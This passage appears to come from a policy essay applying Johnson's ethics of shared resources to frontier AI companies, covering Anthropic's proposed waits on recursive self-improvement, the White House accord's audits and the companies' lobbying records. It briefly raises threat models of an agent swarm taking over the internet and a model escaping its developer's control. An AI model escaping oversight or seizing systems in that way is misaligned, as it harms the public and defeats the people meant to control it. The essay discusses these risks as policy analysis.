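Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives push companies towards recklessness, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow the race down. If the ten herders agreed to freeze every herd at its present size, the one with the most animals would keep his advantage permanently, so the others would have reason to suspect him if the freeze was his idea. The pasture might still need the freeze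 whatever his motive, but his motive is a reason to let someone else set the quotas.

### Fourteen days or ninety

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined principles for a law. Leading companies would have to assess risks, accept tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and pace the frontier more generally. To slow self-improvement, the essay suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety work.

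Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop but Amodei would only slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Anthropic's version, with a 14-day wait for each generation, would then add 84 days, while the legal version, with waits of 60 to 90 days, would add 360 to 540 days, or roughly a year to a year and a half. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, so by his own estimate the legal version might be enough and Anthropic's falls far short.

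Even these totals are too high, because older models can continue the research during each wait. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

If companies had a mimicking duty, Anthropic would have to wait 60 to 90 days now, as its proposed law would require. Johnson would say it has no such duty while its rivals can use their new models at once. The 14 days could still be useful as what he calls pioneering, since Anthropic may learn how to separate safety work from capabilities work, which any legally required wait would also have to do. But Anthropic draws that line itself, and Tech Trenches objects that no outsider could check the six-week delay either, since only Anthropic knew the original date. METR's staff might be able to check such things in future, which is another reason to value the evaluators more than the delay.

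### The White House accord

On 29 September, between Amodei's two essays, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord meets only some of Johnson's requirements for an effective agreement.

| What Johnson requires | What the accord provides |
|---|---|
| Rules of use | Each company must control its own models and keep them from hacking other systems. There is no limit on the pace of development. |
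| Monitoring | An internal team and an outside auditor check the controls and report to a committee of the company's own board. |
| Sanctions | None |
| A way to amend it | The companies meet regularly to set standards, which could later become law. |

The monitoring is the most promising part, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or testing method. Six companies could therefore pass six different audits. Reports to a company's own directors also do little to assure its rivals, and Johnson thinks a herder needs assurance before he can safely hold back.

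A bigger problem is the accord's principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The principle treats the danger as separate accidents, each of which one careful company could prevent, and does nothing about the pressure to outpace competitors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

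Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A moral commitment has some value on Johnson's view, because he accepts that an agreement can rest on custom and thinks sanctions rarely work unless most participants also feel obliged to comply. In the laboratory study of a shared resource, unenforceable promises worked better than punishment, but the participants were not competing for billions of dollars. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting without signing, and no Chinese developer is a party to the accord. It barely counts as an agreement to limit the race, though it could become one if Congress turned the audits into law and added penalties.

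### Who pressed for rules, and who resisted?

Johnson condemns companies that oppose agreements which would effectively solve the problem, so the criticism does not apply to a company that opposes a useless bill. But any company can call a bill useless and praise a better one that nobody has written. A more revealing test is whether the company has backed a rule that would bind it and could pass.

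Anthropic has done a good deal by this standard. In June 2026, Amodei announced a legislative proposal on testing advanced models and said Anthropic intended to give it substantial financial backing. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposal would require developers of the most powerful models to publish risk reports at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire independent evaluators under a rating and assignment system meant to stop developers from picking the most lenient one. The accord that Anthropic signed three months later has no such system.

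Anthropic's record on state laws is harder to judge. In 2025, Amodei publicly fought an attempt by some politicians to block state AI regulation, including existing rules, without passing federal rules to replace it. Johnson's condemnation would clearly apply to any AI company that supported that attempt. But the draft federal law that Wiblin attributes to Anthropic would have stopped states from requiring safety plans. In the November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly be a floor and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". If Wiblin described the draft correctly, either the company has changed its position or it makes an exception for safety plans, which would be a serious exception.

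OpenAI also moved toward supporting regulation, but it started out more opposed. According to its employees, it had resisted regulation before it backed the Illinois and California bills. In September it called for mandatory national rules. Johnson's condemnation would apply to the earlier resistance if the rules OpenAI resisted would have worked, but not to its later support. Brockman made his political donations as an individual, so they are a separate matter. The $25 million gift he abandoned would have been active opposition if the group he meant to fund campaigned against effective rules.

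Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI shouldn't get much credit for signing the accord, since a company can sign a voluntary promise and still lobby against every binding law. Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for standards across the industry. Meta's response to the first bill that would make those standards compulsory will be better evidence of what he meant.

Support for regulation can also be self-serving. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that regulation only companies with many lawyers can follow lets established companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also complains that Amodei has no plan for keeping regulators in check. Anthropic's proposed rules would apply only to models powerful enough to pose catastrophic risks, which partly answers the worry about newcomers. Amodei opposes a full pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable".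 Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would still oppose one if every relevant developer, including those in China, stopped too. If he would, and a pause turned out to be the only effective rule, Johnson's condemnation would also apply to him.

### A herder who could ruin the pasture alone

Johnson limits his argument to users who are too small to damage the commons by themselves, and a leading AI developer may not be one of them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could be capable of taking over the entire internet and doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. One company could release such a swarm by itself. If Amodei is right, that company is more like Johnson's murderer, whose act alone harms someone, than like a herder.

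Anthropic would answer that the total risk is what matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that five companies each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is a little under 10%. If one company stops, that chance falls to a little under 8%. The pause would fail to reduce the total risk only if it made the other four more dangerous, raising each one's chance from 2% to about 2.5% or more.

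The result changes if the company that stops is much safer than the rest. If its own chance of causing a catastrophe is only 0.5%, the benefit of stopping disappears once the others' chances rise from 2% to just over 2.1% each. That small a rise is easy to imagine if the others hire its researchers or no longer have a careful competitor to match. So Anthropic's argument could be sound for a developer that is far more careful than its rivals. But all five companies could use the same argument to keep going, and they can't all be safer than the others. A company that relies on it therefore owes the public independent evidence that it is safer.

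The argument is also weaker when applied to a particular model than to the company as a whole. A developer with good reason to think a new model might escape its control can keep that model switched off while still selling older ones, paying its researchers and lobbying for a law. It loses some of its lead but keeps the influence that Anthropic fears losing.

Amodei seems to accept that some duties don't depend on what competitors do. In the November essay, he writes that if Anthropic came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop", and he doesn't make this conditional on its rivals stopping too. That is hard to reconcile with the company's reason for dropping its pledge in February, which was that the least careful developers would set the pace if it paused, because they would also set the pace if it stopped for safety. His statement fits better with Johnson's argument, since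 Johnson never excused anyone who could do the damage alone.
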